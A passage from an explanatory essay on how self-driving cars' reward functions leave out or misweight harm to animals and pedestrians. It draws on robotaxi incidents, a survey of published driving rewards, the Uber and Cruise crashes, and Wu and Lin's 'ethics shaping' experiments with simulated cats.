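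Waiting would have delayed the passengers slightly and put nobody in obvious danger, so even a tiny weight on the cat's life should have kept the car at the kerb. But a weight only helps if the software knows the animal is there. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that these cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something out of sight still exists. That would explain the accident, but she was judging the system from outside the company. It is unclear from Waymo's report whether the software lost track of the cat or never treated him as a reason to wait. A human driver might not have seen KitKat either, but a woman reaching under the front of the car would have strongly suggested that something was there.

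About four weeks later, another Waymo taxi hit a small, unleashed dog in the same city. In a Reddit post recounted in KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*, a passenger wrote that the car kept going while his family shouted and he tapped at the screen, and that he later walked back. According to Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish report from October 2026, treatment would have cost a little over 300,000 kronor, or roughly $30,000. The owners reportedly couldn't afford it and had the dog put down. Waymo appears to have faced no legal penalty for either death. In a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, Singer and Tse had asked who is morally responsible when a self-driving car hits an animal. Jackie Fielder, the city supervisor for the Mission District, thought there was nobody to hold accountable in KitKat's case. She introduced a resolution asking California to let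 local voters decide whether driverless cars may operate where they live. The resolution would set no standard for how the cars treat animals.

Other reports to NHTSA describe collisions that were probably harder to avoid. In Tempe, Arizona, a car hit an animal that came out of a gap between queuing vehicles, and the animal died. In Austin, what looked like a cat emerged from behind a parked car. In Los Angeles, a car slowed for a domestic animal but still hit it. Slowing shows that the software responds to at least some animals, but not why, since a car that brakes for any solid object in its path would do the same. In Phoenix in December 2024, a car hit a dog lying motionless in its lane, and the NHTSA summary doesn't establish whether the dog was already dead.

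We can't tell from these incidents whether robotaxis are more dangerous to animals than human drivers are. A city spokeswoman quoted in The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025) said human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco, but the city keeps no exact count. At the time, her agency was storing the bodies of twelve cats that cars had probably hit in recent weeks. Waymo reports 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over the same distance, but that figure doesn't measure animal deaths, because a car can kill a cat without a serious crash.

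The official records make such a comparison harder. NHTSA's form for KitKat's death has the entry "No Injured Reported", and its form for the dog adds only "Property Damage". In notes on its safety data, Waymo (2025) judged that three crashes with small animals had changed the car's speed by less than 1 mph. One of the animals was apparently a cat, hit by a car travelling at 35 mph, according to NHTSA. Change in speed is a reasonable guide to whether a crash hurt the people inside a car, but a cat weighs so little that killing one barely changes the car's speed. An engineer who based crash penalties on such data would give the cat's safety almost no importance without having decided to.

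By October 2026, robotaxi companies were competing over animal safety. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, reported that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin stopped at 11 p.m. and that Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as grey kittens on grey tarmac. About a week later, Musk called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting a Tesla update meant to detect animals in the dark, according to *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* (Price, 2026). Tesla relies on cameras, which need light and contrast, whereas Waymo also uses lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and runs its taxis around the clock. Stopping at 11 p.m. to protect pets would imply that Tesla gives animals considerable weight, but the stop may instead reflect the limits of its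 cameras, which are a less appealing reason to give the public.

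## How driving rewards leave out harm or give it the wrong weight

A reward function that leaves out a harm gives it a weight of zero. Designers can also include a harm but set its penalty so low that a car scores better by risking a crash than by staying parked. Engineers sometimes discover an omission only after the car has hurt someone. A wrong weight is easier to find because anyone who has the reward function can check the numbers.

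### Harm outside the car's model

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car whose designers carefully tested that it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. Once on the road, it drives through puddles without slowing down and splashes people nearby. The paper calls this a negative side effect, an undesired effect that occurs in addition to the intended ones. Designers usually don't know what their reward leaves out, unlike Wu and Lin, who omitted the cats on purpose.

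The goal of arriving quickly is reasonable, but the car splashes pedestrians because its reward function counts travel time and leaves out whether pedestrians get wet. Suppose the function subtracts 1 point for each second of travel, and slowing down for a puddle adds 3 seconds. The car loses 3 points if it slows down and none if it splashes someone, so after training it never slows down for puddles.

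A penalty of 10 points for splashing a pedestrian solves the problem only if the program's state records whether anyone is near the puddle. Otherwise the program can't distinguish puddles with pedestrians nearby from those without, and it learns only the average penalty. If there is a pedestrian at one puddle in five, the average is 2 points, and the car still splashes everyone. If there is a pedestrian at every second puddle, the average is 5 points, and the car slows down even on empty streets.

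Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons why designers miss such effects. Some are hard to foresee, some appear only when a machine moves to a place unlike the one where it learned, and some depend on what particular people object to. Testing in a simulator may not help, because designers build the simulator too, and it won't show a car splashing pedestrians if they never thought of that.

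Side effects can also occur when the reward is right but the car lacks a fact about the world. In Boston, seagulls standing in the street stopped self-driving cars, because the cars would not run into obstacles and their software lacked the information that gulls move when a car edges forward. Engineers later added it. Changing the penalty for hitting gulls would have been the wrong fix, since nobody wanted the cars to hit them. Edging forward is still dangerous for some animals, such as a cat that has crawled under the bumper.

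Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties. The table applies these to a splashed pedestrian and to a dog killed by a car.

| Property | Splashing a pedestrian | Killing a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Unpleasant, rarely dangerous | Fatal to the dog |
| Reversibility | Clothes dry | Irreversible |
| Avoidability | Avoidable unless every route has puddles | Often avoidable at lower speed |
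| Frequency | Common in wet weather | Rare on any one trip |
| Stochasticity (certain or a matter of chance) | Nearly certain at speed beside a deep puddle | A matter of chance |
| Observability | The car may not detect the splash | The car may not detect a small animal |
| Exclusivity (whether the harm stops the task) | The trip continues | The trip can continue |

The last property helps explain why these harms go unnoticed. Designers will probably find a side effect in testing if it stops a machine from finishing its task. But a car that has splashed someone or run over a cat can still deliver its passenger on time, and a test that measures only completed trips will record a success.

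The properties also determine which remedies are suitable. The most direct remedy is to correct the model or the reward function. This can make the driving worse or create new risks, so the car needs thorough testing before it returns to the road. For milder harms, engineers can keep the existing reward, add a penalty for the harm, and limit how much worse the car may do its main task. If the limit is one extra minute per trip, the car slows down for puddles until it has used up that minute, then drives through the rest at normal speed and splashes pedestrians. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider this approach unsuitable for safety-critical harm because it gives the task priority over avoiding harm.

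Another remedy is to forbid the machine to change certain features of its surroundings without asking a person. This works better for a household robot that might break a vase than for a car, which can't wait for an answer in the middle of a junction. Other methods penalize any departure from a baseline, such as the state the world would be in if the machine had done nothing. That can discourage harmless changes along with bad ones. Some researchers instead reward a machine for preserving its ability to do other tasks later. This seems poorly suited to cars, because a car that kills a cat can still complete its later trips.

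People can also change the surroundings instead of the machine. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2021) points out that this works even when the machine's model cannot represent the harm. A city could drain the puddle or put a fence between a road and a wood full of deer. But like most of the methods above, this one assumes that the harm is not safety-critical. Where a car might kill people, the remaining option is to redesign the model and the reward and then test the car again, which is expensive.

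### Eight checks on published rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) examined the reward functions in 19 papers from 2017 to 2020 on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. They also developed eight checks for problems in a reward function, most of which don't require a trained car. Failing any of the first five checks reveals a fault, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

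| Check | What counts as failing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Paying for a style of driving, with no assurance that this leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 paid for a style of driving |
| 2. Order of preference | Scoring a trip above one that people agree is better | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Accepting more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | Paying for bad behaviour that the trained car shows | One mild case |
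| 5. Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Adjusting the reward until the trained car drives acceptably | 8 of 8 whose designers described the process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Failing to publish the full reward and training conditions | 9 of 10 |

Knox and colleagues based the fifth check on their own list of what a driving reward should include, from fuel use to the effects on people outside the car, and they call this exercise highly subjective. For the first check, they looked closely at eight of the 13 rewards and found that none of those papers discussed whether the extra reward terms were safe. One of the nine rewards in the second and third checks came from a racing video game, where crashing matters less.

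The second check compares a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would choose the parked car, but the crash scores higher under seven of the nine rewards. One of the seven came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It adds 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and it subtracts 2 for leaving the lane completely. It subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage, which a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress would cancel out. A car that leaves its lane completely and crashes at 60 km/h halfway along a one-kilometre route scores 500 + 3 − 2, or about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

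The CARLA reward discourages crashing mostly because a crash ends the trial and the car loses the points for the remaining distance. The car loses 500 points if it crashes halfway along the route but only 10 if it crashes ten metres from the destination, even though hitting a pedestrian is just as harmful there. At any given point on the route, the loss is also the same whether the car hits a person or a lamp post.

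Other rewards in the survey do include pedestrians but weight harm to them oddly. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, has a crash penalty that rises with the square of the car's speed. This is sensible because faster collisions do more damage, but the penalty is the same for a pedestrian as for a fixed obstacle. In another system, CIRL, the car loses 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and 50 for hitting anything else, such as a tree or a pole. It also loses 100 points for every tenth of a second that it overlaps the sidewalk, so two-tenths of a second on an empty sidewalk is penalized more than hitting a pedestrian. If the simulator had dogs, hitting one would presumably carry the same 50-point penalty as hitting a pole.

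All eight groups of researchers who described their methods set the weights by trial and error, changing them until the car drove well enough. Nobody seems to have chosen these exchange rates as a moral position. Trial and error can find weights that work with one learning program in one simulator, but it gives no reason to think that they reflect how bad each harm is. A mistake in a situation that rarely arises during training may also never show up.

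### How much crash risk a reward accepts

The third check finds the level of crash risk that is acceptable under a reward function. It compares staying parked with driving, which ends in either a safe trip or a crash, and finds the crash probability at which the two options score equally. Driving scores higher at any probability below that.

An earlier version of the paper, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), works through the reward arithmetic for a car learning to cross junctions, an example from a 2018 paper by David Isele and others. The reward function subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 when the car reaches the other side. A safe crossing takes about 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps, and a car that stays put uses the full 20 seconds, or 100 steps.

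| Outcome | Points for time | Points for crash or arrival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Cross safely | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |

If q is the probability of a crash, driving and parking are equally good when

0.8 × (1 − q) − 10.1 × q = −1,

which gives q = 1.8 / 10.9, or about 0.165. A car that crashed at one junction in seven would therefore score better by driving than by staying where it was.

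To convert this into distance, we divide the chance of a safe crossing by the chance of a crash: 0.835 / 0.165 is about 5.06 safe crossings per crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds half a crossing, which makes 5.56. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so the car travels about 110 metres (0.11 km) per crash. Under this reward function, driving is worthwhile at that crash rate.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from LeTS-Drive, still allows a crash about every kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times as often as legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States, which implies that those drivers go about 2,000 km between crashes. The comparison is rough because it uses police-reported crashes, which leave out many small bumps, and multiplies the rate for that age group by 37 to allow for alcohol. Small errors matter little, though, when the difference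 is a factor of 2,000.

The calculation for the junction also ignores discounting, although the researchers trained the car with a discount factor of 0.99, and it assumes that a car that stays parked until time runs out scores −1. If staying parked scored 0 instead, the acceptable crash probability would fall to about 0.07 and the distance would rise to 0.26 km per crash, which is still a terrible safety standard.

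The junction reward can favour a riskier car over a safer one even when both drive, so the problem remains if a designer dismisses the comparison with parking because the researchers wanted a car that drives. Other things being equal, a lower crash rate brings a higher reward, but a safer car often has to wait longer. Each second saved adds 0.05 points, and a crash scores 10.9 points less than a safe crossing. Saving a second therefore raises the expected reward whenever it adds less than 0.05 / 10.9, or about one chance in 220, to the probability of a crash. A human driver who accepted that much added risk at every junction would have about one extra crash per 220 junctions.

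### Why a larger penalty is not enough

The obvious correction is to raise the penalty for crashing. To match even the drunk teenager's 2,000 km per crash, the car in the example would have to make about 100,000 safe crossings for each crash. A safe crossing scores 1.8 points more than parking, so a crash would have to score about 180,000 points less than parking, which means raising the penalty from 10 to roughly 180,000.

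With that penalty, the car may never learn to drive. Suppose that early in training it crashes at one junction in ten. Under the original reward, its average score is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 10.1, or −0.29, which is better than the −1 for staying parked, so it keeps driving and has a chance to improve. Under the new reward, its average is about −18,000. Staying parked is now far better at its current level of skill, but a parked car gains no experience of crossing junctions, so it can't improve.

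Knox and colleagues don't accept this as a reason for leaving the penalty low. The car needs less leniency as its driving improves, but the harm of a crash stays the same. They suggest starting with a car that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the car improves, so that the final reward reflects the real harm. This seems right in principle, but they haven't tested it and list a practical demonstration as future work.

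A larger collision penalty also doesn't change how the reward weighs different collisions against each other. If hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as hitting a lamp post, multiplying both penalties by 18,000 will make the car more cautious but give it no reason to hit the lamp post rather than the pedestrian. Knox and colleagues suggest, in passing, dividing the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repairs to the car itself. Designers would then have to set a separate number for each.

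They also suggest stating every outcome in money, so the reward needs no separate weights. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At that rate, a trip worth $10 to the passenger justifies a risk of death of about one in 1.2 million. This reward would be much stricter than those in the survey, but it would value an animal at whatever people would pay to save it, giving a pet considerable weight and a raccoon almost none.

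### How a helpful bonus changes what is best

Most of a trip's value comes at the end, when the passenger arrives safely. A program that receives a reward only then cannot easily determine which of its several thousand actions led to it. Designers therefore add small rewards along the way for behavior that usually accompanies good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, can greatly speed up learning.

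A badly weighted penalty can also make bad driving optimal. Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian standing at the kerb. It has a 0.5% chance of hitting her if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance if it changes lanes. With a penalty of 100 for hitting a pedestrian, the expected penalty is 0.5 points for staying and 0.1 for changing lanes, so the car should change lanes. But if the reward also includes a penalty of 1 for every lane change, to discourage weaving, the expected penalty for changing lanes rises to 1.1. The best policy is now to stay in the lane close to the pedestrian, so more training won't fix the problem.

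Two of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely do penalize lane changes, though by different amounts. Another, for the racing game, rewarded the car for staying near the middle of the track. Its designers reported that the car failed to find the best racing line, partly because it kept to the middle. They noticed because they knew what good racing looks like. A designer who sees only that the car learns faster with the bonus may never discover how much better it could have driven without it.

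Shaping can be safe if the designer follows certain rules. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published the best-known method. The designer gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the program the change in potential at each step:

bonus = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is the car's distance along its route. Moving ten metres forward earns 10 points and moving ten metres back loses them, so the car can't collect points by going in circles. If every ending has a potential of 0, the bonuses over a whole trip add up to the same total whatever the car does, so the best policy is the same with or without them.

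Because the potential must be 0 when an episode ends, a car that crashed after 500 metres would go from a potential of 500 to 0 and lose all 500 points. Under the CARLA reward, the car keeps those points, which is the main reason crashing halfway scores higher than staying parked.

Even a reward for real progress is hard to design well. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that stops halfway through every trip with one that completes half its trips and cancels the others before setting off. Under a reward proportional to distance, the two taxis score the same, though hardly any passenger would rate them equally. The problem is how to weight an outcome that matters, and safe shaping doesn't solve it.

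The survey covers published research, so it can't show what companies use in their cars or whether rewards have improved since 2020. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than these eight checks, which it describes as hard to apply by hand. Comparing the reward for crashing with the reward for staying parked takes a few lines of arithmetic, but finding out whether a reward encourages unforeseen behaviour in heavy traffic is harder. The review suggests using software that automatically generates dangerous scenarios as a first step towards finding such behaviour.

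### Two crashes on real roads

Hand-written software can also have gaps and wrong weights. Two crashes in the United States involved situations the designers had not allowed for, though neither is known to be a failure of a learned reward.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

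Besides that omission, the software contained a questionable trade-off. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms. When the delay ended, the car could no longer stop in time, and the design called for hard braking only when it could prevent a collision. The software therefore gave no value to hitting Herzberg more slowly, although a slower impact might have saved her life. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it also criticized Uber's inadequate safety procedures.

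The second crash involved a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs it from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. A pedestrian walked into a crosswalk against the signal and crossed the taxi's lane. During the 2.6 seconds she was in that lane, the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because a machine-learning model predicted that she would leave the lane before the taxi reached her path. She then stopped in the next lane, where a human-driven car hit her and threw her in front of the taxi.

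The taxi had lost track of her by then. According to the investigation, it could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, but it braked too late and ran over her. It stopped and, about a twentieth of a second later, began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. The car stopped early only because the software detected a slipping wheel.

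Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits. It complained that Cruise had not told it about the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November. Koopman cautions that the company's investigation is heavily redacted and probably shows Cruise in the best possible light. The published findings include learned prediction but no reward function, so readers can't tell from them how the software weighed a pedestrian's safety against a blocked lane, or whether it compared them at all.

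A higher penalty for injuring pedestrians probably would not have been enough to prevent the dragging, since the software had no record of anyone under the car. It did have recent evidence of a pedestrian nearby, followed by a collision with something it couldn't identify. If its designers had treated this evidence as even a small chance that someone was trapped, waiting would have been the better choice. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving again.

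## The simulated highway with cars and injured cats

Wu and Lin set no penalty for hitting the simulated cats because they wanted to find out whether a car could learn to spare animals without one. During training, their program compared its choices with human behaviour and gained or lost points where the two differed. On their simple highway, the car must sometimes choose between hitting a cat and hitting another car.

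### The highway from 2004

The simulated highway comes from an older experiment in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). It has three lanes, and the controlled car drives at a fixed 25 metres per second (56 mph), faster than all the others. Three of the car's five actions steer it into one of the lanes, and the other two take it off the road on the left or right. Because the car can't slow down, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Fifteen features describe the car's situation, of which five record which lane or roadside it is in and ten record the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

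Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid writing a driving reward by hand. A good driver balances many things, including following distance, speed, staying well away from pedestrians and not changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. They wrote that they could both drive competently but didn't believe they could state those weights with confidence.

Their method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts with a person's driving and infers a reward that would explain it. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, such as time in the right lane or time in collision. The program measures how much of each feature appears in the person's driving and in that of an arbitrary starting policy. It then finds the weights under which the person outscores that policy by the widest margin, and trains a new policy to score as high as possible under those weights. It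 repeats these steps, comparing the person with all the policies found so far, until no set of weights gives the person more than a tiny lead. A random mixture of those policies then scores almost as well as the person under any weights, so the program doesn't need to find the person's real ones.

One of the researchers drove in the simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" style avoided collisions above all and otherwise preferred the right lane, while the "nasty" style hit as many cars as possible. In another, the driver stayed off the road on the right and came back only to hit cars in the right lane. The program imitated all five. It gave collisions a weight of −0.077 after the nice demonstration and +0.234 after the nasty one. The driver spent about 12% of the nasty demonstration in collision, and the car trained on it spent about 13% of its time in collision.

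A program that learns from behaviour will therefore learn bad behaviour as readily as good. The weights are a poor guide to what the driver valued. In the nice style, the reward for each step in the right lane was 0.032, and the penalty for a step in collision was only about two and a half times that. Nobody would defend that trade-off, and Abbeel and Ng don't claim that the weights are the driver's own. They guarantee only that the learned driving is about as good as the demonstration.

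Other researchers reused the highway. *Designed for Flexibility* (2017) presents a simulator for research on inverse reinforcement learning that can reproduce the highway and other environments. Abbeel and Ng listed pedestrians among the things a driver must consider, but their features covered only the position of the driver's car and its distance from other cars.

### Half a point for running over a cat

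Wu and Lin put cars in every lane and seriously wounded cats, which lie still, in some lanes. The self-driving car again drives faster than all the others. Its three actions are to go straight, move one lane left, or move one lane right. Five of its seventeen features record its current lane. The other twelve record the distance, in coarse steps, to the nearest car and the nearest cat in its own lane and in the lanes on either side.

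The car has no brake, so it can spare a cat only by changing lanes. It can't make the choices in which even a small weight on an animal's life would matter most, such as braking harder for a dog on an empty road.

The reward function subtracts 20 points for a collision with a car and adds 0.5 for driving straight, to discourage needless lane changes.

| What the car does in one step | Points |
|---|---|
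| Drives straight, hits nothing | +0.5 |
| Changes lanes, hits nothing | 0 |
| Drives straight into a car | −19.5 |
| Changes lanes into a car | −20 |
| Drives straight over a cat | +0.5 |
| Changes lanes and hits a cat | 0 |

Since 20 / 0.5 = 40, one collision cancels the bonus for forty steps of straight driving. If we ignore later rewards, the car gets more reward on average by staying in its lane whenever staying adds less than 1/40 to the probability of a crash. Real drivers would change lanes to avoid much smaller risks.

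If a cat is lying ahead and the neighbouring lanes are empty, the car gains half a point by running over it and nothing by going round it. Any penalty above half a point for hitting a cat would make going round it the higher-scoring option.

### Why not simply add a penalty?

Adding a penalty is easy when the designer has already thought of cats, but Wu and Lin were concerned with situations the designer hasn't thought of. Their example is a robot that shops in a supermarket. Its designers would reward it for finding and paying for items, but a decent shopper also helps a lost child and reports a wet floor. Wu and Lin argue that nobody could list every such situation, let alone give each a sensible number. What counts as ethical also depends on circumstances, so a hand-written list may go out of date. These are good reasons to expect gaps in a reward, but they don't show that a penalty is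 a bad way to fix a gap someone has already noticed.

Inverse reinforcement learning would save designers from writing the list, but Wu and Lin see problems with it too. It requires recordings of people doing the same task as the machine, and these are expensive to collect. If only a few people supply them, the machine may pick up their peculiarities. If those people do the task badly, the machine may learn to do it badly too.

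Wu and Lin also cite an objection by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, who argue that inverse reinforcement learning can't infer rules that depend on past events unless the state records enough of those events. At a four-way stop, for example, the driver who arrived first goes first, so the right action depends on the order of arrival as well as on where the cars are now.

*Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* points out that most methods of this kind could handle only state spaces too small to describe real driving fully, partly because each round of the search requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem.

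Ethics shaping, Wu and Lin's alternative, needs an ordinary reward for the task and recordings of people pursuing various other goals, or none in particular. For the shopping robot, the recordings might show people wandering around a commercial district. Such recordings are cheaper, and the variety of goals helps separate ethical behaviour from behaviour that serves a particular goal. If people who are jogging, commuting and window-shopping all step round an injured person, their goals probably don't explain it. Wu and Lin assume that most people usually behave ethically, so anything nearly everyone does or avoids, whatever their goal, should indicate a shared moral rule.

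Their answer to Arnold and colleagues is less convincing. They suggest keeping the recorded choices for each state in a queue, so that new choices replace old ones and a rule disappears when people stop following it. That would help if customs changed over the years, but not at the four-way stop, because the state leaves out the order of arrival however recent the recordings are.

### From recorded choices to a human policy

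Ethics shaping first turns the recordings into a human policy. Wu and Lin took the formula from a method in which people watch a program and label its actions right or wrong. An action's score, Δ, is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and C is the assumed reliability of a label, which Wu and Lin set to 0.95. The probability that action a is the best one in state s is proportional to

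C^Δ(s, a) × (1 − C)^(sum of the scores of the other actions).

Recorded driving has no labels, so Wu and Lin count each recorded choice as one "right" label. They then subtract the average score in that state from every score, which makes the scores add up to 0. The scores of the other actions therefore add up to −Δ(s, a), and the formula simplifies to

[C / (1 − C)]^Δ(s, a) = (0.95 / 0.05)^Δ(s, a) = 19^Δ(s, a).

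Each extra recording of an action thus makes it 19 times as probable relative to the others. Suppose two recorded drivers each had a cat ahead, and one went left and the other right. The probabilities of going straight, left and right are then in the ratio 1 : 19 : 19, or about 0.026, 0.487 and 0.487. The example below uses the rounder figures 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49.

The program's own policy comes from its estimates Q(s, a) of future reward. It converts them into probabilities with the formula

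probability of a = e^(Q(s, a)/T) / (sum of e^(Q(s, j)/T) over all actions j),

so actions with higher estimates are more probable. The constant T determines how strongly the program favours the best one.

### The penalty for driving at a cat

Wu and Lin compare the two policies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each action, we multiply the program's probability by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the human probability, then add up the results. The divergence is 0 if the policies are identical and grows quickly if the program often does something people almost never do.

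Suppose a cat is lying in the car's path and the program, which has so far learned only from the incomplete reward, strongly favors driving straight ahead.

| Action | Program | People | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.70 × ln(35) = 2.49 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.20 × ln(0.41) = −0.18 |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.10 × ln(0.20) = −0.16 |
| Total | | | 2.15 |

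Two thresholds determine whether this difference affects the reward. The program receives a penalty of c_n × 2.15 for an action if it is more likely than people to take it and the human probability is below τ_n, a threshold close to zero. It receives a bonus of c_p × 2.15 if it is less likely than people to take the action and the human probability is above τ_p, a high threshold. Otherwise, the reward stays the same. The designer chooses c_n and c_p, which scale the penalties and bonuses.

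If τ_n is 0.05 and τ_p is 0.8, the program receives a penalty for going straight, because people do so with a probability of only 0.02. Steering left or right earns no bonus, because people choose each with a probability of 0.49, which is below 0.8. The total reward for driving over the cat is 0.5 − 2.15 × c_n. The penalty cancels the bonus for driving straight when c_n is about 0.23, and above that value the car should change lanes if a neighbouring lane is empty.

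When cars occupy both neighbouring lanes and the human policy still favours steering away, the program's better choice depends on c_n. If c_n is 1, driving over the cat scores −1.65 and steering into a car scores −20, so the program does better to hit the cat. Once c_n exceeds about 9.3, the one-step penalty for going straight on is larger than the 20 points for hitting a car. If c_n is 10, driving over the cat scores −21, so steering into a car is the better choice.

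Someone still has to decide how much a cat counts against a car, and in ethics shaping that decision is largely implicit in the choice of c_n. Wu and Lin report results for the best-performing values of c_n, c_p, the learning rate and the discount factor, but they don't publish those values, so readers can't work out how cats were weighed against cars. Choosing values this way is the same kind of trial and error that Knox and colleagues later criticized in their survey of driving rewards.

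Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Ethics shaping has to change the best policy, because under the incomplete reward that policy involves driving over cats. Without that guarantee, designers have to examine what ethics shaping rewards.

### What the size of the penalty depends on

Even with c_n fixed, the penalty for hitting a cat shrinks as the program's policy comes closer to the human one, although the harm to the cat stays the same. If c_n is 1, the penalty in the example starts at 2.15. When the probability of going straight on has fallen to 0.3, with the rest divided equally between left and right, the penalty is about 0.58. At 0.1 it is about 0.08, which is less than the half-point bonus, so the program again has a slight incentive to drive at the cat. If it does so more often, the penalty rises again.

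The penalty also depends on how many people the designers recorded. With two recordings, one left and one right, the divergence is about 2. With twenty, ten each way, the human probability of going straight on becomes so small that the divergence rises to about 20.5. If c_n is 1, hitting the cat then carries a larger penalty than hitting a car, even though the cat is the same and everyone recorded still avoids it. With no recordings, the formula gives each action a probability of one third, and the program receives no penalty or bonus.

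Injured animals and children in the road are rare, so real recordings would contain little about them and a lot of ordinary lane-keeping. Applied as written, the formula would then give the largest penalties to unusual behaviour in common situations, even if it was harmless, and small or no penalties in emergencies. Wu and Lin could avoid this problem because they generated their own data.

Another problem is that the divergence compares whole policies, so all penalised actions in a given state receive the same penalty. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's lane and people nearly always steer right. Going straight would kill her, while steering left would only take the car across a solid white line on an empty road. If people do each with a probability of 0.02, their behaviour shows that both actions are unusual, but not that going straight is far worse. Both actions carry the same penalty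 if the program does each more often than people do. If a van then blocks the right lane and people's recorded choices don't distinguish that situation, ethics shaping gives the car no reason to cross the line instead of hitting the pedestrian.

### What happened in the simulations

Wu and Lin tested the method on three tasks. For each task, they compared the learning method SARSA with and without ethics shaping and graphed the results.

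The simplest task, *Grab a Milk*, takes place in a room of ten by ten squares. A robot starts in one corner and has to reach the milk in the opposite corner, earning 20 points when it arrives and losing 1 for every other step. The room also contains sixteen babies, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by entering its square, but hurts any other baby whose square it enters. Neither effect changes its points in the task. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies, comforted more and learned about as quickly as without it. It also comforted more babies than the simulated people who supplied its data.

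That result is less impressive than it sounds, because those people walked around at random and noticed a crying baby only when they were next to it, while the robot could plan a whole route. The robot also had 48,620 shortest routes to choose from, each 18 steps long, so it could often act kindly with few or no extra steps.

The milk task also illustrates the objection about past events. The robot's state contains only its coordinates, so it can't tell whether it has already comforted a particular baby. Its policy therefore can't express the rule of comforting each baby once, however many recordings the robot has.

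Wu and Lin averaged the results over 150 runs of *Driving and Avoiding*, the task with the cats. Ethics shaping significantly reduced the number of cats hit per episode. They report no significant difference in collisions with cars or in total reward.

*Driving and Rescuing*, also with 150 runs, replaces the cats with elderly people with dementia who are trapped in traffic. The car rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time. Rescuing people is harder than avoiding cats, because the car can avoid a cat by moving to either of the other two lanes but can reach a person only in that person's lane. With ethics shaping, the car rescued many more people and had about as many collisions as without it. It earned slightly less reward, which Wu and Lin attribute to the extra lane changes.

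The car rescues someone by driving through their position. This is an odd way to represent a rescue, so the task is best understood as an abstract test of whether the program can learn to approach something as well as avoid it.

Wu and Lin also claim that ethics shaping makes the learning itself safer, because penalties during training reduce the total number of harmful decisions. The claim has some merit because the state includes the distance to the nearest cat, which lets the program receive a penalty for heading towards a cat before it hits one. But the program still has to make some bad choices before it learns to avoid them, which is harmless only in a simulator.

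### Simulated people who put cats first

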